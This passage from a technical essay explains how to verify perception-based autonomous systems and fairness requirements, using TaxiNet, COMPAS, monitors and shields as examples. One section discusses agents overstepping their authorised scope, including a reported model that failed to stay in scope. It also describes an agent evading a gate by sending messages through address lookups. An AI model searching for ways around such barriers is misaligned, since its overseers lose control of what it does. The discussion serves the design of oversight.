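Salay and colleagues next divide the error rate by conditions that affect only perception. If it rains during 10% of turns and the dry-weather rate is 10⁻⁶, the rate in rain can be up to 3.1 × 10⁻⁵. A lower error rate in dry weather therefore allows a higher one in rain. The total stays within its bound, but the risk may not be acceptable for people who live in wet places.

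The division is a proper deduction, so the only uncertainty is in the evidence for the individual rates and in the claim that the list of patterns is complete. The completeness claim is probably the hardest to support, because a pattern that nobody thought of gets no budget or test.

### From the network back up to the aircraft

Engineers often already have a trained network and need to know how safe the system will be with it. If the network's estimates affect its later inputs, multiplying a few rates isn't enough. For example, an aircraft that misjudges its heading turns the wrong way, and its next image is taken from a worse position. Closed-loop analysis includes this feedback.

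*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analyses TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental taxiing network, which uses a camera image to estimate an aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. In their model, the researchers replaced the camera and the network with a table of error probabilities.

To fill in the table, they ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images from Boeing and counted how often it gave each answer. Such a count is called a confusion matrix. They divided distance into five classes and heading into three, and this is the matrix for heading:

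| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives a probability. When the aircraft is heading straight, TaxiNet has a 67.5% chance of estimating its heading correctly, a 30.4% chance of estimating left and a 2.1% chance of estimating right. Combining these probabilities with simple rules for the controller and the aircraft's movement gives a Markov chain for the whole system. The researchers used the model checker PRISM to calculate the probability that, within a set number of steps, the aircraft leaves the taxiway (more than 8 metres from the centreline) or turns by more than 35 degrees. One calculation for 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second.

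The published probabilities are enough to calculate by hand how often the aircraft turns too far within the first two steps. The aircraft starts on the centreline, heading straight. The controller turns it right with probability 0.266, mostly because TaxiNet estimates that it is heading left. The aircraft is now right of centre and heading right. The probability that TaxiNet's next estimates make the controller turn right again, past the permitted angle, is 0.037. The probability of both turns is therefore about 0.0098. Starting with a wrong left turn adds almost nothing, so the total is about 1%.

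This figure isn't a forecast for a real aircraft, because the model is very coarse and a single turn moves the aircraft from one class to another. But the chain shows which errors are dangerous. TaxiNet is right about 52% of rightward headings. Keeping that accuracy and changing only the kind of mistake it makes on them has a huge effect:

| Mistakes about a rightward heading | Accuracy on rightward headings | Turns too far within two steps |
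|---|---|---|
| as measured | 52% | 0.98% |
| always "straight" | 52% | 0.013% |
| always "left" | 52% | 4.4% |

A network that mistakes right for left is over 300 times as dangerous here as an equally accurate one that mistakes right for straight, but an accuracy requirement can't distinguish them. Zheng and colleagues point out more generally that strong benchmark results for a model don't establish that the system around it behaves correctly.

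Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time guard, which uses rules they extracted from TaxiNet's neurons to predict when the network's estimate is likely to be wrong. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and after too many failures in a row it aborts. The guard accepted 82.1% of the images, and heading accuracy on those was 76%, up from 70% without the guard. By the same hand calculation, the probability of turning too far within two steps falls to about 0.43%, assuming the system always gets an acceptable image eventually.

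The error probabilities are estimates, so the researchers used another tool, FACT, to calculate confidence intervals for the system's failure probability. FACT could not go beyond a setting of four steps within two hours. The researchers also had to leave out errors that never occurred in the data. For example, they left out mistaking left for right, which is rare but still possible, because it occurred in none of 2,101 images.

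Sorting states into classes also hides variation within each class. Cleaveland and colleagues studied a braking system whose simulated detector detects an obstacle with probability 0.62 at 30 metres and 0.38 at 40 metres. A model with one class for that whole range would use about 0.5, which is too high at 40 metres. They therefore widen each class's interval by an estimate of how much the detection probability varies within the class. With this widening, their intervals for the car's safety contained the simulated value for every class width they tried. Without it, the intervals contained that value only when the classes were very narrow, which requires more data because each class contains fewer images.

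### Errors that come together

A confusion matrix does not record the order of images, so two detectors can have the same matrix and differ greatly in how their misses cluster. For example, two detectors might each miss an obstacle in 10% of images, but the first detector's misses are independent, while the second misses again with probability 0.8 after each miss.

| | Independent misses | Persistent misses |
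|---|---|---|
| Images missed | 10% | 10% |
| Probability of a miss after a detection | 0.1 | 0.022 |
| Three misses in a row, starting at a given image | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064 |
| Average length of a run of misses | 1.1 images | 5 images |

If three misses in a row cause a crash, the second detector is 64 times as likely to start such a sequence at any given image. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) similarly found in driving simulations that the length of the periods without detection affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did. A car with a poor detection rate could still avoid a collision if those periods were short enough.

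Păsăreanu and colleagues' model draws a new error at every step, so in a given position TaxiNet's last error doesn't affect its next one. They state that their probabilities assume a fixed distribution of images and test images sampled independently from it. For simplicity, they also treat errors in distance and heading as independent of each other.

The test data gave reason to doubt this. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. Heading accuracy was 91.25% on the bright images and 53.87% on the dark ones. Darkness lasts much longer than one image, so errors must cluster. The researchers built a separate Markov chain for each kind of light and calculated the probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the centreline over two stretches of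 20 steps. They compared the results with those from a pooled model in which the light is drawn at random at every step.

| Lighting | Highest probability of straying too far |
|---|---|
| bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| picked at random at every step | 0.307 |

(All figures are for an aircraft that starts on the centreline and heading straight with a probability of at least 0.9.)

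The pooled figure of 0.307 is ten times the true figure for an aircraft taxiing in bright light and little more than half the true figure in the dark. TaxiNet's overall accuracy suggests that about 57% of the images were dark. If 57% of journeys were entirely dark and the rest entirely bright, the average would be at most about 0.33, so pooling distorted the average only slightly in this case. But it concealed an 18-fold difference between conditions, which an airport could act on by allowing the system to operate only in good light.

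The run-time guard depends more heavily on independence. In the model, each new image passes the check with probability 0.821, whatever happened to the previous one. If the system aborts after three failures in a row, the chance of aborting at a given step is 0.179³, or about 0.006. But the aircraft takes the next image from almost the same place in the same light. If each failure led to another with probability 0.8, the chance would be about 0.11. Păsăreanu and colleagues found the probability of aborting to be very small and took this as a sign that the mechanism works, but the result may be due more to the independence assumption than to the mechanism.

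Redundant sensors raise the same issue. If their errors were independent, a camera and a laser scanner that each miss one person in 300 would both miss the same person about once in 90,000 encounters, which nearly meets the robot's limit of 10⁻⁵. If both fail in dense fog, and one encounter in 1,000 happens in dense fog, they miss at least 100 times as many people as the limit allows.

Engineers can split the chain's states by the light or by the result of the last image, much as they would split *drifting* to give the chain a memory. They then need test images in their original order, labelled with the conditions. Watson and colleagues have a rule for when engineers don't know the order in which conditions will occur. Engineers look for a set of positions such that an aircraft that starts any kind of stretch in the set also ends it there, unless it fails by straying too far. The probability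 of failure in each stretch must be at most ε. The probability of failure over k stretches, in any order, is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 0.03 and ten stretches, this is 0.26. The rule doesn't assume that stretches are independent, because the set limits how badly one stretch can affect the next.

However, it covers only the kinds of light that somebody modelled. Peper and colleagues try to measure whether an old model still fits a new environment. For each state, they use new data to calculate the probability that the error rates lie within the old model's intervals. They recommend the median across states as the overall figure, because states with little data would lower the minimum. But a high median shows a good fit in only half of the states, and the aircraft could fail in the other half. Their theorem about new environments covers the most conservative version of the method,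 so anyone who relies on the guarantee should use the minimum and collect more data.

### Staying within an authorised scope

An aircraft on a taxiway has a short list of bad outcomes. General-purpose agents, which carry out tasks by running programs and using online services, don't. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This is a reasonable ground for delaying a release, but as a requirement it has no truth condition. A first attempt at one is

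P(every action in the task is authorised) ≥ 1 − δ, for tasks drawn from 𝒟

The event inside the brackets is G(action → authorised), a safety property in the logical sense, because a violation occurs at a particular action. Schneider later showed that a monitor that watches a program and can only stop it can enforce safety properties and no others. If "authorised" means that a file, a web address or an amount of money is on a list, a gate outside the model can check every action and block the rest. The requirement on the agent then becomes a requirement on the gate, which is ordinary software. The gate must cover every route, though. If it blocks connections to unknown websites but lets the agent look up their addresses, the agent can still send messages through the lookups.

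Listing the authorised actions is difficult. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing test in a program. Editing the faulty code is clearly authorised and deleting the test clearly isn't, but reasonable users might disagree about changing a settings file that other teams use. "Authorised" is then as hard to define in terms of actions as "pedestrian" is in terms of pixels, with the added problem that people can't agree on the labels. A company can give the word a definite meaning by requiring permission for anything not listed, but the agent may then ask so often that users start approving everything.

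Permitted actions can also add up to a forbidden one. An agent may have permission to read customer records and to send email, but not to email the records. A rule about sequences of actions can catch a copied file, but not hints about the contents in the agent's choice of words. Defining that kind of leak means comparing two runs that differ only in the records and requiring the emails to be the same. This requirement is a hyperproperty, a property of sets of runs, so a monitor that sees one run can't enforce it directly.

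The requirement also has to specify a unit, such as per action or per task. If an agent takes 1,000 actions per task and steps outside its scope once in a million actions, it may do so in one task in 1,000.

The distribution 𝒟 causes the most serious problem, because an agent that meets a barrier may try one way around it after another until something works, whereas pedestrians don't search for a detector's blind spots. The agent's attempts are neither independent nor representative of anything the developers tested. It is safer to treat the agent like the pilot in a Markov decision process and require the barrier to hold against every strategy. Developers can prove this for a small gate that checks actions against a precise list, but nobody can currently prove it for a requirement such as "does what the user would have wanted".

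An agent that refuses every task can meet the safety requirement, just as the car parked in its garage does, so a second requirement for useful work is needed. Because the two requirements conflict, the developers also have to define "reliably" by choosing δ.

### Guaranteed-safe AI and its critics

Some researchers still want proofs for such agents, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) sets out a programme for producing them. It has three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. Others can check the proof without trusting the AI system.

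They argue for proof because tests show only how a system behaved on the cases somebody tried, and a capable system may encounter or create situations that nobody tested. A proof covers every situation in the model. The model need not be exact. It can contain probabilities, intervals and choices left open, as the models of TaxiNet and the braking system do, as long as the real world's behaviour lies somewhere within it. Capable AI systems could also help to write the models and proofs, which has so far been too slow and expensive for people to do alone.

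Andrew Dickson argued against such hopes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof is about symbols, so it applies to the world only as far as the model matches the world. Engineers can describe a computer chip very precisely, but nobody can describe a human body or a society that well, and the worst harms from AI would affect bodies and societies. Even a perfect set of scientific laws would need data about the starting conditions that nobody can collect. He doubts that AI will remove these obstacles soon.

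TaxiNet is a small version of the programme, with a Markov chain as the world model, a PCTL formula as the specification and PRISM as the verifier. Its history supports the critics' point that a world model can omit something important. PRISM computed the result correctly in a fraction of a second, but the world model left out lighting, and accounting for it changed the result from 0.03 to 0.55. If modellers can overlook lighting on a taxiway, they will overlook more in a model of the economy.

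The history also supports the programme, because the model was explicit enough for other researchers to find the omission and repair it. They could not have located it from an accuracy figure of 70%. Zheng and colleagues take a similar view of explicit world models in vehicles and robots. They want every perception component to report when its output is uncertain or it is outside its known conditions, and a simple verified controller to be ready to take over. They acknowledge that sensor noise and unfamiliar surroundings make world models unreliable, and would use the models as a boundary at which to check the system rather than as the truth.

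The two sides disagree about whether anyone can bound the chance that the world model is wrong in a way that matters. Suppose a proof limits harm to 10⁻⁷ per hour in the model, and the engineers are 99% sure that the model covers the real world. The proof then makes them at most 99% sure that the limit holds, and proving a limit of 10⁻⁹ would not change that. On a taxiway, they can raise that confidence by measuring light, rain and paint, but nobody has a list of what to measure for an agent that can write to anyone about anything.

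For now, the critics seem right about such agents as a whole, but the programme looks more promising for the barriers around them. Engineers can write the model of a computer needed to prove that no request leaves it except through the gate, but proving that the requests passing through the gate are harmless requires a model of everyone who might receive them.

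## Fairness as a comparison between groups and individuals

A limit on total harm doesn't determine who bears the harm. The delivery robot, for example, met its overall detection rate but missed one wheelchair user in ten. A fairness requirement compares how a system treats different groups or individuals, so whether the system meets it depends on at least two probabilities or two decisions.

"Fairness" has a different meaning in model checking, where fairness assumptions rule out runs in which a process keeps requesting a turn but never gets one. For example, the LTL formula GF request → GF granted requires that if requests occur infinitely often, grants do too. A lending program that eventually answers every application is fair in this sense even if it rejects every application from a woman.

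### Five definitions and what each one needs

A bank uses a classifier f to decide whether to grant loans. A is the applicant's group, a or b. Y is 1 if the applicant would repay, and Ŷ is 1 if the bank grants the loan.

| Definition | What must hold | Needed besides the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| demographic parity | P(Ŷ = 1 given A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 given A = b) | a population model |
| equalised odds | P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1 | a population model and true labels |
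| predictive parity | P(Y = 1 given Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 given Ŷ = 1, A = b) | a population model and true labels |
| individual fairness | if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, then f(x) = f(x′) | a similarity measure d |
| counterfactual fairness | P(Ŷ_a = 1 given x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_b = 1 given x, A = a) | a causal model |

In the last row, Ŷ_b is the decision that the same person would have received as a member of group b.

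The first three definitions compare rates, which are defined only for a specified population of applicants. True labels are harder to get than a population. A bank finds out whether its borrowers repay, but never whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can therefore measure predictive parity from its own records, but can't measure equalised odds without further assumptions.

Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), depends on a model of what causes what. Suppose the bank approves anyone who earns at least $20 an hour, and a woman who earns $18 applies. In one causal model, employers pay women $4 an hour less for the same skills. As a man she would have earned $22 and received the loan, so the bank violates the requirement. In another model, sex has no effect on pay, and the women in the data earn less because they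 live in a poorer region. She would have earned $18 as a man too, so the bank meets the requirement. If all the women in the data live in the poorer region and all the men in the richer one, no amount of such data can show which model is right.

Exact equality is too strict for a real system, so engineers allow a tolerance. This tolerance has no standard form. It can limit either the difference between the two acceptance rates or their ratio, and a system can pass one test and fail the other. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) call the difference "demographic parity" and the ratio "disparate impact". In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) call the ratio "demographic parity" and give 0.8 as a common lower limit.

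| Acceptance rates | Difference (limit 0.1) | Ratio (limit 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 2% | 0.03, passes | 0.40, fails |
| 90% and 75% | 0.15, fails | 0.83, passes |

The ratio in Boetius and colleagues' formula also has only a lower limit. If a bank accepts 90% of the disadvantaged group and 10% of the advantaged one, the ratio is 9 and the bank passes.

Demographic parity can also fail when no decision-maker treats the groups differently. Suppose one university department admits 20% of applicants and another admits 60%, whatever their sex. If 80% of women apply to the first department and 80% of men to the second, the university admits 28% of women and 52% of men. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) uses such a case to motivate conditional statistical parity, which compares only people who share some legitimate factor, here the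 department. Somebody has to decide which factors are legitimate. If the university underfunds the departments that women prefer, comparing applicants only within each department hides the problem.

### Why the definitions conflict

Suppose 100 people from each group apply, and 60 in the first group and 30 in the second are qualified. The bank could use any of three rules.

| Rule | Accepted | Share of qualified people accepted | False-positive rate | Precision |
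|---|---|---|---|---|
| accept exactly the qualified | 60 and 30 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| accept 45 from each group, the qualified first | 45 and 45 | 0.75 and 1 | 0 and 0.21 | 1 and 0.67 |
| imperfect classifier | 60 and 30 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.30 and 0.086 | 0.8 and 0.8 |

A perfect predictor meets equalised odds and predictive parity but not demographic parity, because the two groups' acceptance rates differ by 0.3. A second rule achieves demographic parity by rejecting 15 qualified people from the first group and accepting 15 unqualified people from the second group.

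The third rule has the same precision and the same miss rate in both groups, yet an unqualified person in the first group is three and a half times as likely to be accepted. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that this is a matter of arithmetic. If p is the share of a group that is qualified, then

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

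In the first group, the classifier accepts 48 of the 60 qualified people. At a precision of 0.8, it must also accept 12 of the 40 unqualified people, so the false positive rate is 0.30. In the second group, it accepts 24 qualified people and 6 of the 70 unqualified people, so the rate is about 0.09.

Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, ProPublica reported that COMPAS had given a higher-risk label to 45% of black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that the label was about equally reliable for both groups, since 63% of black defendants with the label reoffended, as did 59% of white defendants with it. Both claims were correct. Black defendants had a reoffending rate of 51% and a miss rate of 28%, while white defendants had rates of 39% and 48%. With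 these rates and Northpointe's reliability figures, the identity gives false-positive rates of 44% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants.

Here a false positive harms the person it concerns, whereas in lending it benefits the applicant at first but can harm them when the loan falls due. A requirement for "equal false-positive rates" should therefore also state who benefits from a positive answer.

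### What the impossibility results prove

Chouldechova's identity implies that if the share of qualified people differs between two groups and precision is equal, the false-positive and miss rates cannot both be equal. The exceptions are classifiers that never accept an unqualified person and classifiers that never accept a qualified person. Classifiers of the first kind can still reject qualified people. For example, a very cautious bank that accepts 80% of the qualified people in each group and nobody else meets both predictive parity and equalised odds.

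*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result about risk scores. It considers three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who turn out negative. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. The paper also proves that nearly meeting all three requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

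For demographic parity and equalised odds, the conflict takes one line. If both groups have the same true-positive and false-positive rates, then

gap in acceptance rates = gap in base rates × (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

When the groups' base rates differ by 0.3, the bank can satisfy demographic parity exactly only by accepting qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, so its decisions carry no information about who is qualified. If the bank allows a gap of 0.1 between the groups' acceptance rates, its true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most 1/3, or about 33 percentage points.

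Tolerances reduce the conflict by an amount that depends on the base rates. If 31% of one group and 30% of the other were qualified, the imperfect classifier's false-positive rates would be 0.090 and 0.086, a difference hardly anyone would call unfair. With base rates of 60% and 30%, no useful tolerance removes the conflict.

Another reply is that the base rates may be wrong. Courts record arrests and charges, not offences. If the police arrest members of one group more often for the same behaviour, that group's measured reoffending rate is too high, and a classifier can satisfy predictive parity for arrests while exaggerating how often the group's members offend. This is a reason to doubt the label, but it doesn't refute the theorem, which applies to whichever label the engineers use.

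In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden questions whether the conflicting conditions are requirements of fairness at all. He imagines people in two rooms, each carrying a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads. In a simple version, that chance is 0.6 for every coin in the first room and 0.4 for every coin in the second. The best predictor uses only the markings, and predicts heads for everyone in the first room and tails for everyone in the second. Among people whose coins land tails, it is wrong about everyone in the first room and no one in the second, yet it treats nobody unfairly, because it doesn't use the room to make its predictions. Hedden concludes that, of the standard statistical criteria, only calibration within groups could be necessary for fairness.

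The example works because a coin's chance is a fact about the coin, marked where everyone can read it. A bank can't read an applicant's chance of repaying. It predicts that chance from income and postcode, which may be accurate evidence for one group and poor evidence for another. The chance itself may also be low because of earlier discrimination. Unequal error rates in a real system are therefore a reason to look for a cause, even if they don't prove unfairness.

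### Logics that compare several runs

PCTL can't compare two probabilities with each other. Engineers can subtract them outside the logic, but the requirement then isn't a formula that a tool can check as a whole. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour introduced a logic for such comparisons in *HyperPCTL* (2018). It adds variables that stand for the starting states of different runs, and allows arithmetic on their probabilities:

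∀σ ∀σ′ (a_σ and b_σ′ → P(F accepted_σ) − P(F accepted_σ′) ≤ 0.1)

This means that if one run starts in a state labelled a and another in a state labelled b, the first run's probability of reaching acceptance is at most 0.1 higher than the second's. A second formula with a and b swapped limits the gap in the other direction.

A small Markov chain models how the population moves through an application process. The state "a applies" leads to *qualified* with probability 0.6 and to *unqualified* with probability 0.4. For "b applies", the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. A qualified applicant is accepted with probability 0.8 and an unqualified one with probability 0.1.

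- From "a applies", acceptance has probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52.
- From "b applies", it has probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31.

The gap is 0.21, so the formula is false. The first transition models the population, so a bank that opens a branch in another town has to change it. Equalised odds holds automatically in this chain, because both groups pass through the same *qualified* state and each transition depends only on the current state. Testing equalised odds requires separate *qualified* and *unqualified* states for each group.

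To evaluate a formula with two state variables, a checker runs two copies of the chain side by side, a technique called self-composition. A chain with 1,000 states then yields a million pairs of states, and a third variable yields a billion triples. For models that also leave choices open, such as Markov decision processes, the general problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve it in every case.

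HyperPCTL can also state joint events across runs, which subtracting probabilities can't. Suppose a bank decides each application by tossing a fair coin. Any two applicants have the same probability of acceptance, so the difference between their probabilities is zero. But the probability that two identical applicants receive different decisions is 0.5. The bank therefore meets a requirement for equal chances but violates one for equal decisions.

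### Individual fairness as a hyperproperty

In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), Dwork, Hardt and colleagues proposed individual fairness, the principle that a system should treat similar people similarly. Individual fairness is a hyperproperty because a violation always involves a pair of similar people who get different results.

The yes-or-no version in the table has the same flaw as local robustness, since only a classifier that gives everyone the same answer can satisfy it everywhere. Dwork and colleagues avoid this by letting the classifier choose at random, provided that two applicants' probabilities of acceptance differ by no more than the distance between them. For example, the probability could rise steadily from 0 at $15 an hour to 1 at $25, so that two people whose pay differs by 10 cents have chances that differ by 0.01. A classifier can then satisfy the formula without treating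 everyone the same, but the bank has to defend deciding some loans by lottery.

Morettin and colleagues keep the decisions fixed and make the requirement probabilistic. They draw two people independently from the population and bound

P(f(x) = f(x′) given that x and x′ are less than ε apart)

Suppose scores are uniform between 0 and 100, the bank accepts scores above 50, and people count as similar if their scores differ by less than 1. One in 199 similar pairs has a member on each side of the cut-off, so the probability that two similar people get the same decision is about 0.995. However, a person who resembles nobody else in the population hardly ever appears in a similar pair, so an arbitrary decision about that person barely changes this probability.

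The moral question is which similarity measure d to use. Suppose a woman and a man are equally skilled, but she earns $18 after a $4 penalty and he earns $22. The bank may treat them differently if d measures wages, but not if d measures skill.

Boetius and colleagues object to avoiding the choice by comparing only people who differ in the protected attribute, such as sex, and in nothing else. A bank can satisfy this requirement trivially by withholding the attribute from the classifier. Morettin and colleagues show why withholding it doesn't help. They trained a small network to predict whether someone earns more than $35,000 a year from their weekly hours, experience and hourly wage, using artificial data in which women had lower wages. The network never received anyone's sex. As its accuracy rose to 0.9 during training, its demographic parity ratio fell drastically, because wages carried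 information about sex.

On data without the wage penalty, another network reached the same accuracy, but over about 20% of the input space, raising one of the inputs lowered the predicted income, which is obviously wrong. An engineer who checked only accuracy and demographic parity would have missed this.

### Proving fairness for an assumed population

To verify a group requirement, a tool needs the classifier and a mathematical description of the population. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues built the first well-known tool of this kind, FairSquare, in 2017. It divides the space of possible applicants into boxes, finds boxes in which every applicant gets the same decision, and adds up the probabilities of those boxes. Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama presented VeriFair in 2019. It draws simulated applicants from the population until it can give a verdict at a chosen confidence level.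 FairSquare's answer is certain for the assumed population, while VeriFair's has a small chance of being wrong.

Boetius and colleagues also use boxes, but choose and test them with faster techniques from ordinary neural-network verification. Their method, branch and bound, is easy to follow by hand when there is only one input. Suppose the bank accepts incomes above $36,000, and incomes are uniformly distributed from $0 to $80,000 in the disadvantaged group and from $0 to $100,000 in the advantaged group. The tool starts with one box per group and repeatedly halves a box that it hasn't yet proved to be all "yes" or all "no". Each box proved to be all "yes" raises the lower bound on its group's acceptance rate, and each box proved to be all "no" reduces the upper bound.

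| Splits per group | Disadvantaged group's rate | Advantaged group's rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.67 to 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 to 0.63 | 0.63 to 0.75 | 0.67 to 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 to 0.56 | 0.63 to 0.69 | 0.73 to 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.53 to 0.56 | 0.63 to 0.66 | 0.81 to 0.90 |

After five splits, the lower bound on the ratio is 0.81, so the tool has proved the requirement of 0.8 without finding the exact ratio, 0.86. If the exact ratio were 0.8, the bounds would keep getting closer to it and the tool would never finish. Engineers can avoid this by proving a slightly higher threshold.

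For a neural network, the hard step is showing that every input in a box gets the same answer. The tool calculates the range of values each layer can produce for those inputs and passes that range to the next layer. The ranges are wider than necessary, so the tool may fail to confirm this for a box where it is true, but the ranges get tighter as the boxes shrink.

Morettin and colleagues' weighted model integration translates the classifier into a logical formula, lists every region in which the classifier behaves linearly, and integrates the population's density over each region. This gives an exact probability, and the method also handles random forests and populations represented by learned models. However, the number of regions can become very large. Integration also becomes harder with every added dimension, and individual fairness doubles the number of dimensions because it compares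 two people.

| Tool and task | Inputs | Network | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairSquare, income benchmark | 2 to 3 | 1 or 2 hidden neurons | median 44 seconds |
| Boetius and colleagues, same benchmark | 2 to 3 | 1 or 2 hidden neurons | median 4 seconds |
| Boetius and colleagues, MiniACSIncome | up to 7 | 10 hidden neurons | under 30 minutes |
| Boetius and colleagues, MiniACSIncome | 8 | 10 hidden neurons | no result within an hour |
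| Morettin and colleagues, local robustness | 3 | 3 hidden layers of 32 | 46 minutes on average for the hardest group |

The medians in the first two rows cover only the problems that both tools solved. Boetius and colleagues' tool also solved four that FairSquare couldn't finish in 15 minutes. The last row covers robustness because Morettin and colleagues didn't report times for fairness.

MiniACSIncome is Boetius and colleagues' own benchmark, built from US census data. The network predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the tool must decide whether it satisfies demographic parity between the sexes. The number of possible people grows from 38,000 with four inputs to 2.4 billion with eight. Checking every possible person was faster than branch and bound for up to three inputs, but slower for more. Enlarging the four-input network to 10,000 neurons hardly affected the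 verification time. But the larger networks predicted no better, so they may have learned an equally simple rule, and the result is weak evidence about networks that need that many neurons.

The same bounds can be used outside fairness, to estimate how often a network violates a safety property. On one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, Boetius and colleagues' tool proved within ten seconds that between 0.17% and 2.92% of inputs violate such a property, and within an hour it had narrowed this range to between 1.12% and 1.75%. An exact method had needed almost nine hours to compute the share as 1.43%. A sampling tool took 65 seconds to give an upper bound of 3.61%, which is looser than the ten-second bound and holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty.

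Sampling is likely to be the better method when there are more inputs. A tool that draws 50,000 simulated people from each group can estimate each acceptance rate to within 0.009 at a confidence level of 99.9%, whether a person has 8 attributes or 800. Boetius and colleagues prefer certainty for critical uses, but their population is a Bayesian network, a model of how attributes depend on each other, which they fitted to the census data. It will differ from the real applicants, and nobody has bounded by how much. Removing a 0.1% chance of a larger sampling error helps little if errors in the assumed population could change the ratio from 0.81 to 0.75.

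### Monitoring live decisions

A monitor uses the actual decisions, so it doesn't need an assumed population. Henzinger and colleagues model the bank and its applicants as a Markov chain with unknown probabilities. After each decision, their monitor takes less than a millisecond to output an interval for the fairness value, such as the gap in acceptance rates.

A pointwise sound monitor is right with probability at least 1 − δ at each moment, while a uniformly sound monitor has a probability of at least 1 − δ of never being wrong at any time. The difference matters if somebody will act the first time the interval looks bad, because a pointwise sound monitor that runs forever can be practically certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

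If part of the state is hidden, for example because the monitor sees an applicant's group but not their credit score, the pointwise error for a probability estimated from single observations is

√(log(2/δ) × 9τ / 2t)

where t is the number of observations and τ is an upper limit on the chain's mixing time, roughly how long it takes to forget where it started. For the uniform guarantee, log(2/δ) becomes log(π²t²/3δ).

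The monitor needs far more decisions than a method that assumes independence. Suppose half the applicants belong to each group, the bank accepts 60% and 30% of them, and τ is 1. The monitor must estimate four probabilities, two for each group: how often the group applies, and how often it applies and succeeds. It needs about 57,000 decisions to conclude with 95% confidence that the gap lies between about 0.18 and 0.42, or about 350,000 for the uniform guarantee. If the engineers know that decisions are independent, a standard bound for independent trials gives an interval of that width after about 1,300 decisions. Henzinger and colleagues also offer much tighter monitors for chains whose states are all visible.

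The formula also assumes that the chain has already settled into its long-run behaviour, never changes, and doesn't cycle with a fixed period. The lending example, as described, returns to its starting state after exactly three steps, so engineers would have to record each application and its decision as a single step. A more serious problem is that a bank's applicants change with the economy. Engineers also can't read τ off the data, and if they guess it too low, the interval will be too narrow.

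Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) show in *Algorithmic Fairness* that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. They represent decisions as coin tosses and consider a process that produces only tails up to step k and only heads afterwards. A monitor that has recorded only tails can't determine whether the switch is still to come, so it can't estimate the long-run share of heads. It can always report the exact share so far.

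Baumeister and colleagues' monitor reports something close to that. It groups events by person, treats the people as independent trials, and checks whether estimated rates differ by more than a threshold. To prevent alarms after the first few decisions, each estimate starts from a prior guess γ with weight κ:

estimate = (successes + γκ) / (trials + κ)

With γ = 0.5 and κ = 100, the gap between the estimates for groups with true rates of 0.6 and 0.3 would on average exceed a threshold of 0.1 after about 50 people from each group. The prior can also cause false alarms when groups differ in size. If the bank accepts 20% of people in both groups and has decided on 1,000 people from one and 20 from the other, the estimates are 0.23 and 0.45. The gap of 0.22 is entirely due to the prior, which still dominates the smaller group's estimate. Baumeister and colleagues give no error bound and choose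 κ and the threshold by simulation.

Baumeister and colleagues replayed COMPAS screenings from 2013 and 2014 and monitored them for equalised odds. (One published formula for the false-positive part is actually the true-positive part, because it conditions on people who did reoffend.) A prediction counts as a false positive only after two years without reoffending, so the monitor could not report on false positives until early 2015. It then detected a gap above 0.1 in less than a month, but by then COMPAS had made every prediction in the data set. Baumeister and colleagues respond that courts use such tools for many years. Demographic parity needs no labels for reoffending, so a monitor for it could have started at once, but it would have measured a different kind of fairness.

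### Fairness shields

A monitor only reports, whereas a shield, also called an enforcer, can change decisions. Cano and colleagues distinguish the average outcome so far from the average probability behind those outcomes, and what a shield should protect depends on this distinction. A lottery gives everyone the same chance but can easily favour one group over a short run. With one choice of settings in Baumeister and colleagues' simulations, a lottery for university places triggered 187 times as many alarms as a method that deliberately balanced the acceptance rates of men and women.

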